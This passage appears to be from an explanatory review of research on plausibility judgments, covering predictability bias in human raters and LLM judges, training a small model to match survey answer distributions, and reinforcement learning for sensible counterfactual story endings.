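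When raters judge plausibility, a bias toward predictable text is hard to separate from good judgment. A familiar sequence of events often makes more sense than an unfamiliar one, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that very improbable text is often defective. Text quality falls at both ends of the probability range, so raters who choose the more predictable of two replies may be rejecting nonsense or rewarding a cliché. Comparing equally correct replies helps separate the two, but such replies can still differ in how much sense they make.

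Language models used as judges show a similar tendency. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work showing that a model's apparent preference for its own writing is partly a preference for any text it can easily predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), cited by Ali and colleagues, compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from aggregation, since models also share much of their training text and developers use similar methods.

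Some researchers try to restore variety without changing how they combine votes. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps good but rare replies when selecting training data. Another method prompts a model to give several plausible replies and the probability of each.

### Training a model to match a spread of answers

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, to give answers in the same proportions as people do. Its first training data came from 1,506 multiple-choice questions in American opinion surveys, and it was trained with the ordinary soft-label loss. One question asked how high a priority the government should give to spending more on education. The target was 54% for "a top priority", 34% for "important, but not a top priority", and the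 rest for two lower priorities.

On unseen questions, training reduced the average earth mover's distance from the human answers to 0.13, compared with 0.22 over the whole dataset before training. Adjusting the sampling temperature by the same amount for every question reduced it only to 0.17. Adjusting it separately for each question reduced the distance to 0.11, but this used the human answers to the test questions. Training can therefore change which answers the model predicts will be more popular, as well as make it less confident.

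Training on one topic usually helped with others. For instance, training on questions about politics or the COVID-19 pandemic improved predictions about trust in institutions. But the model became less accurate on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, which have one correct answer. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over the option letters may have interfered with the model's ability to choose one.

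The second dataset, survey questions from the game show *Family Feud*, is closer to plausibility. The show surveys 100 people, who each give a typical example of something. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 said newspapers, 4 said road signs and 2 said billboards. Here Jo measured the total variation distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Training reduced the distance on new questions from 0.74 to 0.67, so the model was still far from matching people. The share of questions on which none of its answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

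This training also damaged the model's longer writing. The model cut off about one story in three and more often repeated a story about a girl in a village. Its jokes became more varied, but it consistently left out the punchline, as in "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability. A simpler explanation for the missing endings is that the model had learned to stop after a few words, because every answer in its training data was short. Training on one popular answer per question might have had the same effect, but Jo did not test that. The experiment shows that a model can learn a spread of answers, but it does not show how the model's behaviour would differ under another aggregation rule.

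### Stories that make sense

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, trained language models on a task much closer to plausibility. The model has to write a new ending for a very short story in which one event has changed. In one story, Kimmy's trip to Paris now begins with a plane crash that kills everyone on board, so an ending in which she enjoys the museums no longer makes sense.

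Three of the researchers rated 200 retellings from 1 to 3 on whether they were logical (free of contradictions), rational (connected throughout) and complete. They disagreed most about logic. On average, one rater's logic scores correlated at only 0.24 with the median of the other two, compared with 0.46 for rationality.

In one case, three raters disagreed about the logic of a story in which Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and then looks for something else he can afford. Two raters gave it a 3, so the median is 3. One of them assumed that Evan had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his everyday cash. The third rater gave it a 1 because someone without money can't afford anything.

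Liu and colleagues used the medians to choose automated judges, not to train the models directly. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a judge scoring 16 endings for each story. One version rewarded overall quality, and another rewarded narrative structure, such as a disruption followed by an attempt to deal with it. A different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the finished models. The last column is the average of each story's lowest score, because the researchers consider a story undesirable if it fails on any criterion.

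| Llama 3.1 8B | Logical | Rational | Complete | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 2.21 |
| Trained to imitate human endings | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 2.26 |
| Rewarded for overall quality | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Rewarded for structure | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Human endings | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.81 |

Even here, the way scores are combined changes a ranking. Imitation ranks slightly ahead of examples in the prompt when the three criteria are combined by taking the lowest score, but behind when they are averaged (2.59 compared with 2.63). Imitation produced complete stories that often contradicted the new event, and averaging lets completeness make up for the contradictions.

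Rewarding structure gave the best result for all three models tested, as measured by the lowest score. Another team member, who didn't know which model had written which ending, preferred the endings from the Llama model trained with rewards to those from the one trained by imitation 72% of the time. So reinforcement learning can make short stories more sensible, at least according to one automated judge and one reader.

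Liu and colleagues did not vary how they combined different people's ratings, so we can't tell from the study whether majority labels, averages or the full spread would have produced better stories. The 200 rated retellings would also be a small training set. A direct test would need many more human ratings, combined in several ways into training sets of equal size, and a new group of readers to judge the resulting stories. Those readers' individual scores would show whether an ending like Evan's had become clearer to everyone or only to the two raters who had already accepted it.
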